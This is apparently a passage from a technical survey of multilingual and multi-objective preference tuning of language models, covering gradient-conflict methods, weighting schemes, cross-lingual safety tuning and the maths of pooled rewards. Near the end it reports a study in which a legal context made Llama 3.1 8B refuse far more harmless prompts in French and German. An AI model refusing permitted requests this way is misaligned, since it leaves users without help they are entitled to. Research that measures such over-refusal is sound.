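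### Conflict between languages

Wang and colleagues soon looked for the same thing in multilingual models. Their bilingual models did worse than separate ones on Arabic and Telugu, and when they computed both languages' gradients every ten steps of pretraining, they found that the gradients sometimes conflicted. They also tested simpler explanations. Cutting the French or Russian text from over 13 million sentences to 100,000 made little difference to the English scores, so even a small corpus seems able to interfere. Adding a related language, Marathi alongside Hindi or Kannada alongside Telugu, didn't restore the scores either.

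Giving each language its own feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, raised the average score for finding names from 84.7 to 86.5, close to the 86.9 of the separate models. But the score for learning the task in English and performing it in another language fell from 57.4 to 13.8. Wang and colleagues' solution was to add small language-specific layers and train them so that the shared layers worked better for every language. It scored 86.1 on the first test and 61.5 on the second. Because language-specific layers also add parameters, their success is about as consistent with limited capacity as with conflicting updates.

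In *Gradient Vaccine*, Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020) measured conflict on a much larger scale. They trained translation models with 375 million parameters on 25 languages to and from English, and every thousand steps they compared the gradients for the same 3,000 sentences in all the languages. Related languages had similar gradients. They then trained models to translate from English into French and one other language, and the French translations were better when the other language's gradients were closer to French's. This is only a correlation, and related languages may help each other for other reasons.

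A single similarity score for the whole model can also hide differences between layers. As training went on, the gradients for French and Hindi went from agreeing to conflicting in the first layer of the decoder, which writes the translation, and from conflicting to agreeing in the first layer of the encoder, which reads the English.

Many pairs of languages had gradients with positive similarity, so PCGrad rarely changed them. Gradient Vaccine is a variant that gives each pair of languages its own target, a running average of how similar their gradients have been in each layer. When the similarity drops below the target, the method adds enough of one gradient to the other to bring it back up. PCGrad is the special case in which every target is zero. If French and Spanish usually had a similarity of 0.4, Gradient Vaccine would correct a drop to 0.2, but PCGrad would not, because 0.2 is still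 positive.

The gains from PCGrad and Gradient Vaccine were modest. On translation from English into French, Czech, Hindi and Turkish, ordinary joint training averaged 22.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. PCGrad averaged 22.7, and one version of Gradient Vaccine averaged about 23.3. On French, a model trained only for that language scored 41.8, the joint model 37.2 and this version of Gradient Vaccine 38.8, which recovered about a third of the loss from joint training. The remaining loss probably came from limited capacity or from French's smaller share of training, though it may have come from conflicts that the method cannot repair.

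### Filtering preference pairs by gradient

Li and colleagues' ConGrad brings gradient conflict into preference training, but it changes the data instead of the update. It works in rounds:

1. The current model writes four answers to each prompt and scores them itself from 0 to 5. The best and worst answers form a preference pair. If all the scores are the same, there is no pair.
2. From the second round onwards, the method computes the gradient of each pair and its cosine similarity to a combined direction saved from the previous round. It keeps the most similar half of each language's pairs.
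3. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, plus a term that discourages long answers. Meanwhile the method keeps a running average G of each language's gradients, replacing G with γG + (1 − γ)g after each batch, where g is the new gradient and γ is between 0 and 1.
4. At the end of the round, PCGrad projects the languages' averages off one another. Their sum is the combined direction for the next round.

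Storing ten full gradients for a model with 8 billion parameters would take a lot of memory, so Li and colleagues compress them. They multiply each weight matrix's gradient by a fixed random matrix that reduces one of the gradient's dimensions to 64. A 4,096 by 4,096 gradient shrinks to 4,096 by 64, a sixty-fourth of its size. Multiplying by the same random matrix again gives an approximation of the original gradient. The approximation is accurate enough for comparing directions but adds some error to the ranking.

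They tested the method on Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B, using 1,000 English prompts and machine translations of them into nine other languages. They trained the joint model on a different set of 100 prompts for each language. For comparison, they trained a separate model for each language on all 1,000 prompts. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model, so a win rate above 50% means training helped.

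The table shows the win rates for Llama after five rounds. The reward filter is a simpler method that keeps the pairs with the largest gap between the model's own scores for the two answers.

| Language | Separate models | Joint, unfiltered | Joint, reward filter | Joint, ConGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 52.5% | 61.8% | 69.8% | 72.0% |
| Chinese | 71.2% | 64.6% | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| Portuguese | 59.2% | 66.0% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
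| English | 55.8% | 54.6% | 58.9% | 57.9% |
| Korean | 76.0% | 75.0% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Spanish | 60.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| German | 64.0% | 63.0% | 66.3% | 71.5% |
| Arabic | 71.3% | 64.0% | 59.5% | 64.9% |
| Japanese | 76.5% | 74.0% | 76.5% | 84.0% |
| French | 73.8% | 74.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Average | 66.08% | 66.52% | 70.64% | 72.58% |

On Gemma, ConGrad's win rate peaked at 68.57%, compared with 67.72% for the reward filter and 59.53% without filtering. It fell to 64.71% in the next round, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

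### Interference or noise?

Li and colleagues conclude from these gains that languages interfere with each other in preference training and that ConGrad reduces the interference. The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own baseline, in which joint training without a filter caused no loss on average. On Llama, the unfiltered joint model did about as well as the separate models with a tenth of the prompts per language. On Gemma, it did much better, scoring 59.53% in its best round compared with 49.14% for the separate models in theirs.

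Arabic and Chinese each did about 7 points worse in the joint Llama model, while Italian, Spanish and Portuguese gained 7 to 9. But the separate Arabic model had ten times as many Arabic prompts as the joint model, which could explain its advantage without any harm from the other languages. The effect of the filter doesn't fit interference as an explanation well either. If the filter worked by removing interference, the languages that did worse in the joint model should have gained the most from it. Chinese did gain 10.8 points, but Arabic gained only 0.9, the least of all ten languages, and Italian gained 10.3 although joint training had already helped it.

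The filter could also have helped by removing bad labels. Swapping a pair's labels changes the sign of the difference between the two answers' scores in the DPO loss, which reverses the gradient. A pair with a similarity of +0.3 to the combined direction would therefore have −0.3 with its labels swapped. As long as most labels are right, ranking pairs by this similarity tends to push mislabelled ones towards the bottom, even with a single language. Here the labels came from fairly small models grading their own answers, so many were probably wrong.

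The reward filter, which uses no gradients and doesn't compare languages, achieved about two thirds of ConGrad's gain on Llama and nine tenths of it on Gemma. Li and colleagues think that ConGrad removes some noisy pairs. In one round, the two filters shared 54% of their selected pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The overlap is statistically significant but small, so ConGrad must be doing more than reproducing the reward filter's selections. It may be detecting different mistakes, or real conflicts.

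Li and colleagues also trained Llama on the half of the pairs with the lowest similarity. Its win rate was 64.06%, against 66.32% for a random half, so even the most "conflicting" pairs made decent training data. ConGrad raised the win rate in Hindi from 65% to 73.75%, though the training data contained no Hindi. This could be because it selects pairs with cleaner labels, or pairs whose lessons carry over between languages.

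One could separate these explanations by ranking each language's pairs against that language's own average gradient. If this worked as well as ConGrad, conflict between languages would explain little of the gain. Li and colleagues' baselines don't include this test. Their results show that the filter is useful but are only indirect evidence of interference.

### Losses without gradient conflict

One objective can also suffer when the gradients hardly conflict. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on several objectives at once, such as solving a mathematics problem correctly, briefly and clearly. These objectives are not groups of people, but the problem has the same form as when groups with different tastes share prompts, because every answer gets a score on every objective.

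Lu and Jiang tried nine existing ways of combining the objectives and one of their own on three small models. They counted a run as interference when one objective fell clearly from its peak while another improved. On mathematics problems, 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. All but one of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models. With the same training, Qwen3-1.7B usually improved on all three objectives. To check that combining the objectives caused the drop, they also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone. Its accuracy ended at 53.5%, compared with 35.9% when it trained on all three objectives with equal weights.

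Yet the cosine similarities between the objectives' gradients were mostly zero or positive on all three models. Noise pulls these measurements towards zero, so some weak conflict may have gone undetected, but a developer who checked only for negative cosines would have seen little cause for concern.

Lu and Jiang propose a different measure. Let r_m be the score for objective m and s the weighted sum of all the scores. In an idealised version of training, they prove that a small step of size η changes the average of r_m by about

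η · Cov(r_m, s)

where Cov is the covariance across the answers that the model currently writes to a prompt, averaged over prompts. An objective improves if the answers with a high total score also tend to do well on that objective. With two objectives and weights λ₁ and λ₂, the covariance for the second is λ₁·Cov(r₁, r₂) + λ₂·Var(r₂). This has the same structure as the example with two parameters, where g₂·(g₁ + g₂) = g₁·g₂ + |g₂|². The variance of r₂ takes the place of the squared length, so an objective has little influence if all the model's answers score about the same on it.

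The measure worked on a test of following instructions. "Helpfulness", which here meant only length up to 150 words, had a negative covariance with the total for 42% of prompts, and it fell slightly while the model got better at obeying constraints. The measure failed on mathematics, where accuracy fell from a peak of about 50% to 36% even though its covariance with the total was positive for nearly all prompts.

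Lu and Jiang's explanation is that the law covers only the next step, not the outcome of a long run. The reward for brevity may have made things worse here. It went to answers shorter than the average so far, so the target kept falling as answers shrank from 989 tokens to about 113. That may not have left enough room for the working. A fixed length limit might have done less damage. These results are a good reason to track every group's performance throughout training rather than rely on a measurement at a single step.

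### Choosing new weights at every step

MGDA, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, is an older alternative to projection. At each step it chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. For g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), the weights are about 21% and 79%. The combined gradient is then (0.14, 0.64), and the update lowers each loss by 0.42η. For a given step length, no other direction lowers the loss more for the group that gains least.

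MGDA gives more weight to shorter gradients. A group whose loss is already close to its minimum has a tiny gradient, so it gets nearly all the weight, and training stalls while the other groups still need to improve. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) corrects for this by dividing each gradient by its loss before choosing the weights, then applying those weights to the original gradients. Groups that still have a large loss relative to their gradient get more weight. On a toy problem where two losses share the same optimum, this method reached the optimum in 265 steps, while equal weights took 1,201 and plain MGDA never reached it.

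Once the groups' losses differ, MGDA with this correction no longer guarantees that an update won't raise any group's loss. If group 1's loss in the example is twice group 2's, the new weights are about 38% and 62%, and group 2's loss rises again, though only slightly. This should matter less at the start of DPO training, when the model is identical to its reference copy and every group's loss is therefore log 2 (about 0.69).

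Vári-Kakas and colleagues then used DPO to train Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B on four objectives: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. They measured wins minus losses against the best answers in the dataset. On Gemma, their method beat equal weights on all four objectives, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. It was also the only method that improved Gemma's overall quality by a statistically significant amount over the starting model (2.3 points). On Qwen, every method improved overall quality significantly, and theirs improved it by 4.7 points.

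The small gains were perhaps to be expected, because the four objectives are scores for the same answers, and honesty and truthfulness overlap heavily. Vári-Kakas and colleagues add that DPO keeps the model close to its reference copy whatever the objective, which makes the gradients look more alike. The team has not yet run a harder test with groups that want opposite things.

### The case for fixed weights

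The PCGrad direction in the example, (1.92, 2.24), is equal to 1.2g₁ + 2.8g₂, so a developer could have stepped in the same direction by weighting the groups 30% and 70%. Any weight for group 2 between about 64% and 83% would have lowered both losses. PCGrad finds suitable weights automatically and can change them from step to step, but it isn't obvious that this leads to a better model than fixed weights would.

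When losses are convex, every Pareto-optimal model minimizes some weighted sum of them, so a developer could reach all of these models by trying different fixed weights. The losses of neural networks are not convex, and some good compromises may be unreachable with any fixed weights. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested whether this matters in practice. They trained models to translate from English into French and Chinese, varying the share of French from 10% to 90%, and plotted the resulting trade-off between the two languages. PCGrad, MGDA and three other methods all produced models on the same curve. In most runs, the weights these methods chose barely changed during training.

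For French and Romanian, fixed weights did better on new text than the specialised methods, which settled close to equal weights. French had 41 million sentence pairs and Romanian only 610,000, and a fixed split of roughly 30% to 70% gave the best results on both languages at once.

The specialised methods are also slow because they need a separate gradient for each task. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, this cut training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using the same time to train a deeper model with fixed task weights improved both languages, which none of the gradient methods had done. This is what one would expect if limited capacity is part of the problem.

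Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, went further and didn't tune the weights at all. They added up the losses and used standard techniques against overfitting, such as stopping training early. No specialised method consistently beat this on their image and robot-control tasks. They suspect that gradient methods work partly by preventing overfitting, and that earlier comparisons with poorly regularised baselines therefore made these methods look better than they were. Xin and colleagues also blame poor tuning. In their experiments, which few learning rates they tried affected the results six to seven times as much as the random seed.

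Both studies predate current methods for aligning language models, and the newer evidence is mixed. In Lu and Jiang's instruction-following test, weighting all objectives equally with fixed weights was one of only three methods out of ten that kept all three objectives at a reasonable level. MGDA got a perfect score for helpfulness, but its answers satisfied 54% of the constraints, compared with 69% for equal weights. On mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, however, equal weighting was the only method that produced interference. Its accuracy fell 20 points from its peak, while most of the adaptive methods kept improving on all three objectives.

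Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when that objective's covariance with the training signal drops below a target. On the instruction task, they also trained a version with the weights fixed from the start at COVER's averages. It satisfied 67.6% of constraints, against 71.4% for COVER, which they see as a sign that the timing of the weight changes matters. But the fixed version scored higher on helpfulness, 76.4% against 72.9%, so COVER's result looks more like a different compromise than a better model.

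The compute needed to tune fixed weights grows quickly with the number of groups. There are 92,378 ways to divide 100% among ten languages in steps of 10%, and each one would need a training run. A developer may be able to do some of the search on small models. In a study of vision tasks, *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the best weights stayed fairly similar as networks got deeper or wider. This is less certain for languages, because the interference from adding a language depends on the size of the model.

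Most of the evidence for gradient methods comes from comparisons with untuned weights. The main Gradient Vaccine experiments used a single sampling temperature, Li and colleagues weighted all ten languages equally, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues compared their method with equal weights only. A developer who finds that one group is losing out should therefore try raising that group's weight first. This requires no per-group gradients and provides a baseline for judging more complicated methods.

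## What alignment tuning does across languages, dialects and countries

Li and colleagues' DPO experiment is one of several studies of tuning a model's behaviour for many groups. Few of these studies can show whether improving results for one group made them worse for another, because most either don't compare training with and without the other group's data or don't report results for each group separately.

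### Two studies from 2024

The first two studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models are long out of date. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) asked in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* how many languages preference data should cover. They started from Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that had supervised fine-tuning in 23 languages but no preference training.

English prompts were translated into the other languages, and the same reward model picked the better of two answers in every language. The resulting preference data could therefore show little variation between languages in what counts as a good answer, and no differences in how demographic groups rate answers.

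The team trained with DPO and with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the tuned model's answers with the original model's on 200 prompts per language. The table shows the tuned model's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

| Training data | English, DPO | All 23 languages, DPO | English, RLOO | All 23 languages, RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | +18.5 | +2.7 | +9.0 | +7.5 |
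| 10,000 in each of 5 languages | +22.0 | +4.7 | +25.0 | +18.6 |
| About 2,200 in each of 23 | +8.0 | +9.9 | +16.0 | +16.0 |
| 10,000 in each of 23 | +26.5 | +11.2 | +18.0 | +16.4 |

The first three mixtures have the same total number of examples, so going from one language to 23 cut the English data from 50,000 examples to about 2,200. The English DPO score fell from 18.5 to 8.0. Dang and colleagues interpret this fall as negative interference, but the reduction in English data could explain it just as well.

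The second and fourth mixtures make a cleaner comparison because both contain 10,000 English examples. Adding 18 languages raised the English score by 4.5 points under DPO and lowered it by 7 under RLOO. With only 200 prompts, each score has a standard error of six or seven points, so either change could be noise. The averages over 23 languages are more precise and show that training on languages besides English helped overall. Much of the benefit went to languages with no preference data of their own. After RLOO on five languages, the other 18 scored +19.4.

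Dang and colleagues break down results by language only for the largest mixture. Under DPO, Spanish was the only language in which the tuned model lost more often than it won (−10.5). Under RLOO, with the same mixture, Spanish scored +19.0, so mixing in the other languages was not enough to cause the loss.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, studied dialects and countries as well as languages, and reported results for each group. They compared four released chat models with their Llama 2 and Mistral base models, and didn't train any models themselves. The chat models' training data differed in amount, source and content, so most of the differences in results can't be traced to any one group's data.

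The dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the language model had to guess the word from the transcript. The base models were right about 5% to 8% of the time in every dialect. The fine-tuning that turned Mistral into a chat model called OpenChat raised accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian and 20.3 for Indian. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Accuracy still rose for Indian and Nigerian English, so this is not negative interference.

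Alignment tuning also improved results in most languages. On a reading comprehension test in nine languages, no chat model got significantly worse in any language. On a second test, which required finding answers in a passage, the chat models Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, since Tülu's was 13.1% other languages, though it was meant to be English, while Zephyr's was 99.9% English.

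All four chat models got worse at this test in Bengali. Tülu's data had 71 Bengali examples among about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's fine-tuning data had none. Zephyr's Bengali score fell by 9.7%, almost certainly because it was trained on data in other languages, so this is negative interference measured against the base model.

Ryan and colleagues measured how closely each model's answers to 245 survey questions matched the answers of people in each of seven countries. The Llama 2 base model was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, but its chat version was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The gap in favor of the US over Jordan grew from 0.3 points in the base model to 4.5 in the chat version, and the gap over China grew from 1.4 to 3.1. Agreement with Germany and Australia changed about as much as agreement with the US. These figures are relative, so they don't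 show that agreement with Nigerians fell.

The preference data may not have caused the shift. Starling's reward model ranked 19 to 21 countries much as American poll respondents do, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.93 with a 2017 poll. But the language model trained with it barely picked up these rankings and still ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference training has little effect on subjects its prompts don't cover.

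### Adding languages without taking data away

Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing interference directly, because they keep all of each language's data when they add other languages.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*) built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. They used DPO to train two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Other developers had already removed the models' refusal behavior, so any refusals after training would come mainly from the new data. Each training mixture included 2,889 pairs per language.

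The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer to 1,400 test prompts in each language. Before training, the averages were 59% for the smaller model and 68% for the larger one.

| Language | 8B, own language only | 8B, English only | 8B, all twelve | 70B, English only | 70B, all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| German | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
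| Italian | 4.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| French | 1.1% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 3.6% | 9.2% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
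| Latvian | 8.1% | 6.2% | 8.9% | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| Average | 3.2% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

After English-only training, the larger model still gave harmful answers to almost a fifth of the harmful Slovenian prompts. Training on all twelve languages led to fewer harmful answers in every language, including English. The twelve-language mixture also had twelve times as much data, so the amount of data may have helped as well as the variety of languages.

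On the smaller 8B model, the twelve-language mixture had the worst average of the four mixtures, although Krasnodębska and colleagues describe it as the safest at both sizes. In eight of the twelve languages, the joint model did worse than a model trained only on that language's pairs. These eight include all six languages that the team classes as low-resource, from Polish down to Latvian in the table. For Polish, Czech and Slovak, the gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts.

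Adding English to a mixture of the other eleven languages made the 8B model worse in all six low-resource languages, with harmful answers rising from 2.0% to 5.8% in Polish and from 3.6% to 9.2% in Slovak. The same addition made the 70B model better in five of the six, as one would expect if the 8B model got worse because of its limited capacity. But the 70B model's rate of harmful answers in Polish fell from 8.3% to 0.6%, a suspiciously large effect for one added language, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

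English-only training also reduced the share of the 8B model's answers that were in the same language as the question, by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The table doesn't include this drop. A Slovak speaker may get a safe answer in a language they can't read.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, made the same kind of comparison for general instructions. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six other languages. The model being tuned wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. They then trained the model with DPO, pairing the best answer to each prompt with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the translated prompts and translations of the original answers.

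The researchers tuned one model per language and one on all seven languages together. The table shows how the scores of EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model, changed on tests of reading, knowledge, common sense and grammar, in points out of 100.

| Language | DPO, own language | DPO, all seven | Supervised, own language | Supervised, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.0 | +1.1 | −5.3 | −8.5 |
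| German | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.4 | −3.8 |
| English | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −3.9 |
| Spanish | −1.3 | +0.9 | −2.9 | −4.8 |
| French | +0.6 | +0.8 | −2.0 | −6.6 |
| Italian | +3.6 | −1.3 | −7.6 | −9.9 |
| Dutch | +0.2 | 0.0 | −3.9 | −6.5 |
| Average | +0.7 | +0.4 | −3.1 | −6.3 |

On average, pooling made little difference to DPO. Five languages did better in the joint model, some only slightly, while Dutch did slightly worse and Italian scored 4.9 points lower than with its own model. The Italian result is uncertain because it rests on only three datasets. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only the highest-scoring answers instead of using DPO, Italian gained 5.0 points from pooled data and 1.2 from its own data. On aya-3B, a smaller model, DPO changed no language's score by more than 0.6 points, with or without pooling.

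Supervised fine-tuning gave a much more consistent result. All seven languages did worse in the joint model than in their own single-language models, and the same was true of aya-3B. Negative interference could explain this, but so could longer training. The joint model went once through all seven sets of examples, so it trained for seven times as many steps, and more training on translated answers may do more damage whatever the language. Comparing the joint model with one trained on 140,000 Italian examples would show how much of the Italian loss was due to the other languages.

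Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish provide clearer evidence, because the mixture had no data in those languages. Joint supervised training lowered their scores by 5.2 to 8.2 points, so data in other languages must have caused the drop. After joint DPO, the same three languages gained 0.2 to 0.5 points. Zhang and colleagues credit DPO's use of comparisons, which remain informative even if both answers are badly translated. However, their learning rate for supervised training was 40 times as high as for DPO, which may also explain part of the difference.

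### Learning from other languages' preferences

When a language has few reliable preference pairs, developers can use another language's data to guide its training. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, take a model that has gone through DPO in English and use its implied scores to label answers in other languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, apply a similar idea to safety. They begin with the "reward gap", which measures how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one:

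gap = log M(safe | prompt) / |safe| − log M(unsafe | prompt) / |unsafe|

The vertical bars around an answer stand for its length in tokens, so answers aren't penalized for being long. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English but only 0.05 in Swahili. The model failed to refuse 9% of the harmful prompts in English and 57% in Swahili.

MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimisation, trains the model to reproduce the English gap in the other languages. For each pair of answers, it minimises

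(β · gap in the target language − gap in English)² + |h − h_ref|²

The English gap is computed from a frozen copy of the model, so it does not change during training. β is a constant. In the second term, h is the model's internal representation of the English prompt, and h_ref is the frozen copy's representation of the same prompt. This term keeps the model's handling of English close to what it was before this training.

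Zhao and colleagues compared MPO with nine other methods, including DPO, on the same 700 pairs, 100 in each of seven languages. Because each language's share was fixed, the experiment doesn't test the effect of changing the mix. It also has no models trained on each language separately, so it doesn't show how well a model would have done in each language without data from the others.

On a test with 315 harmful prompts, MPO cut Llama's average failure rate from 31.9% to 6.0% and lowered the rate in every language. Five of the other methods lowered the average but raised the rate in Swahili. R-DPO, for example, cut the average to 26.5% but raised the Swahili rate from 37.8% to 46.7%. On a second test, R-DPO again made results in Swahili worse, but the other four methods improved them considerably. Those four methods' worse Swahili results on the first test may therefore be due to chance or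 to the particular prompts.

The choice of reference language affected results across all the languages. With Arabic in place of English, the average failure rate fell only to 17.0%. With Bengali, it rose to 58.2%, and the rate in English rose from 14.6% to 35.6%. Llama barely distinguished safe from unsafe answers in Bengali to begin with, so training it to match Bengali in the other languages weakened the distinction there too. For Qwen2.5, a model strong in both Chinese and English, Chinese was a better reference than English.

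Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, use other languages to find a good starting point. Ordinary joint training looks for parameters θ with a low average loss across the source languages. Meta-learning looks for parameters that will have a low loss after a small amount of further training. With one practice step of size α, the goal for each language is to minimise

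L(θ − α∇L(θ))

where ∇L is the gradient of that language's loss. In each round, the method takes a practice step on some of a language's pairs, measures the loss on fresh pairs, and uses the result to adjust the starting point. It then trains on the target language as usual. Setting α to zero removes the practice step and leaves ordinary joint training, which serves as one baseline. The other is DPO on the target language alone.

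Every method gets the same number of pairs in the target language. The two that use source languages also get up to 20,000 pairs from those languages, so they have more data in total than DPO alone. Results are broken down by target language. With only 100 target-language pairs, meta-learning's win rate against the untuned model was up to 33.4% higher than the baselines'.

When more data was available, the results for BLOOM, a model with 7.1 billion parameters, were less clear. The table shows its win rates.

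| Target language | Target pairs | DPO alone | Joint training first | Meta-learning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 8,000 | 64.9% | 56.9% | 65.2% |
| Catalan | 8,000 | 59.5% | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| Romanian | 8,000 | 59.1% | 63.0% | 64.5% |
| French | 40,000 | 67.4% | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| Catalan | 40,000 | 68.2% | 71.1% | 68.2% |
| Romanian | 40,000 | 65.3% | 69.6% | 67.3% |

Preference data from other languages usually helped. The exception was French with 8,000 pairs, which did 8 points worse after joint training than with DPO alone. With 40,000 pairs, it did 6 points better. More French data should not by itself turn interference into a gain. The source languages may have left the model at a poor starting point that 8,000 pairs couldn't correct, but chance is at least as likely an explanation.

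For French with 100 pairs, Lin and colleagues found that source data in Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi worked about as well as data in Romanian, Catalan, Italian and Spanish. Preference data may teach general habits of answering that carry over between languages more easily than vocabulary or grammar. But the win rates come from a reward model trained on the same kind of preference data, not from French speakers' judgments.

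The main results cover only the target languages, so they don't show how adapting a model to French affects its behavior in Romanian. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a separate copy of the model for each target language, but would need to retest a single shared model in the source languages.

### Helpfulness, refusals and general knowledge

Preference training changed general knowledge very little. Dang and colleagues tested their models on school and professional exam questions in 15 languages, and no language's score fell by more than 0.6 points under either method. Krasnodębska and colleagues used a similar test, Global MMLU, and no language's score fell by more than 0.8 points with any of the four mixtures. The twelve-language mixture lowered the average score by 0.3 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger one.

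MPO lowered Llama's average score on such questions by 0.7 points and its Swahili score by 1.9 points. But its Swahili score on school mathematics rose from 40.8% to 53.6%.

Helpfulness is harder to measure because another model usually scores it. On open-ended requests, Zhang and colleagues' joint DPO version of EuroLLM beat the original in all seven languages, with win rates from 53.8% in Danish to 58.4% in Dutch. Its win rate in Italian was 54.5%, even though its Italian scores on the structured tests had fallen. The tuned version of aya-3B beat the original in every language under one judge, but under a second judge its win rate was 49.3% in Danish and 47.4% in English.

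Training models to refuse requests can also affect their ordinary writing. Krasnodębska and colleagues had a model grade answers to 50 everyday requests per language. In the 8B models, fluency and correctness fell more in the low-resource languages than in the others. In the 70B models, fluency mostly improved, but correctness tended to fall, again most in the low-resource languages. A test of exam knowledge would not detect these losses.

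MPO's second term keeps the representation of English stable, but it mostly benefited speakers of other languages. Without it, Llama refused harmful prompts slightly more often on average, but its score for following instructions over several turns fell from 5.25 to 4.86 out of 10. The English score hardly changed, while Japanese fell from 5.26 to 4.41 and Bengali from 4.11 to 3.46.

Refusals differed most between languages. Harmful prompts alone are not a sufficient test, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on them. A model can also serve speakers badly by refusing harmless requests, and this varies by language too. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports a test with harmless prompts that sound harmful. Adding a supreme-court context made Llama 3.1 8B refuse more of them, with refusals of prompts about violence rising from 15% to 40% in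 French and from 13% to 54% in German. For Apertus, the same context had a much weaker effect in German than in French.

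## When groups want different answers to the same prompt

When members of two groups send the same prompt but want different answers, even a larger model has no way to match its answer to the group. How often each group gets the answer it wants depends on how training combines their preferences.

### What a pooled reward learns

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function and r is the reward. Suppose group u supplies a share s_u of the judgements on this pair, and its members prefer A with probability p_u. Across all the data, the probability that a judgement favours A is

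p = s₁·p₁ + s₂·p₂ + … + sₖ·pₖ

If the reward model predicts that A wins with probability q, its average loss on the pair is

−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

The derivative with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. The best-fitting reward therefore reproduces the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares of the data. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive this for any number of groups. Solving σ(r(A) − r(B)) = p gives the reward gap:

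r(A) − r(B) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Suppose 80% of the judgements come from people who always prefer A and 20% from people who always prefer B. Then p = 0.8 and the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. A single group whose members each choose A four times out of five would produce the same gap, so the pooled data don't show whether people mildly agree or are sharply split.

### How tuning enlarges a majority

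In the next step, the developer tunes the language model M to maximise

average reward − β·KL(M, M_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log( M(y|x) / M_ref(y|x) ) over the answers that M gives, and it measures how far M has moved from the frozen starting model M_ref. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The best possible M has a known form:

M(y|x) is proportional to M_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

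The odds of A against B are therefore the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(gap/β). If the starting model is equally likely to produce A and B, and the gap is ln 4, the odds are 4 to the power 1/β. With β = 1 they are 4 to 1, the same as in the data. With β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, they are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1. DPO gives the same odds because it fits the same judgements.

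The table shows how often the tuned model gives answer A if it starts out indifferent.

| Judgements favouring A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% |

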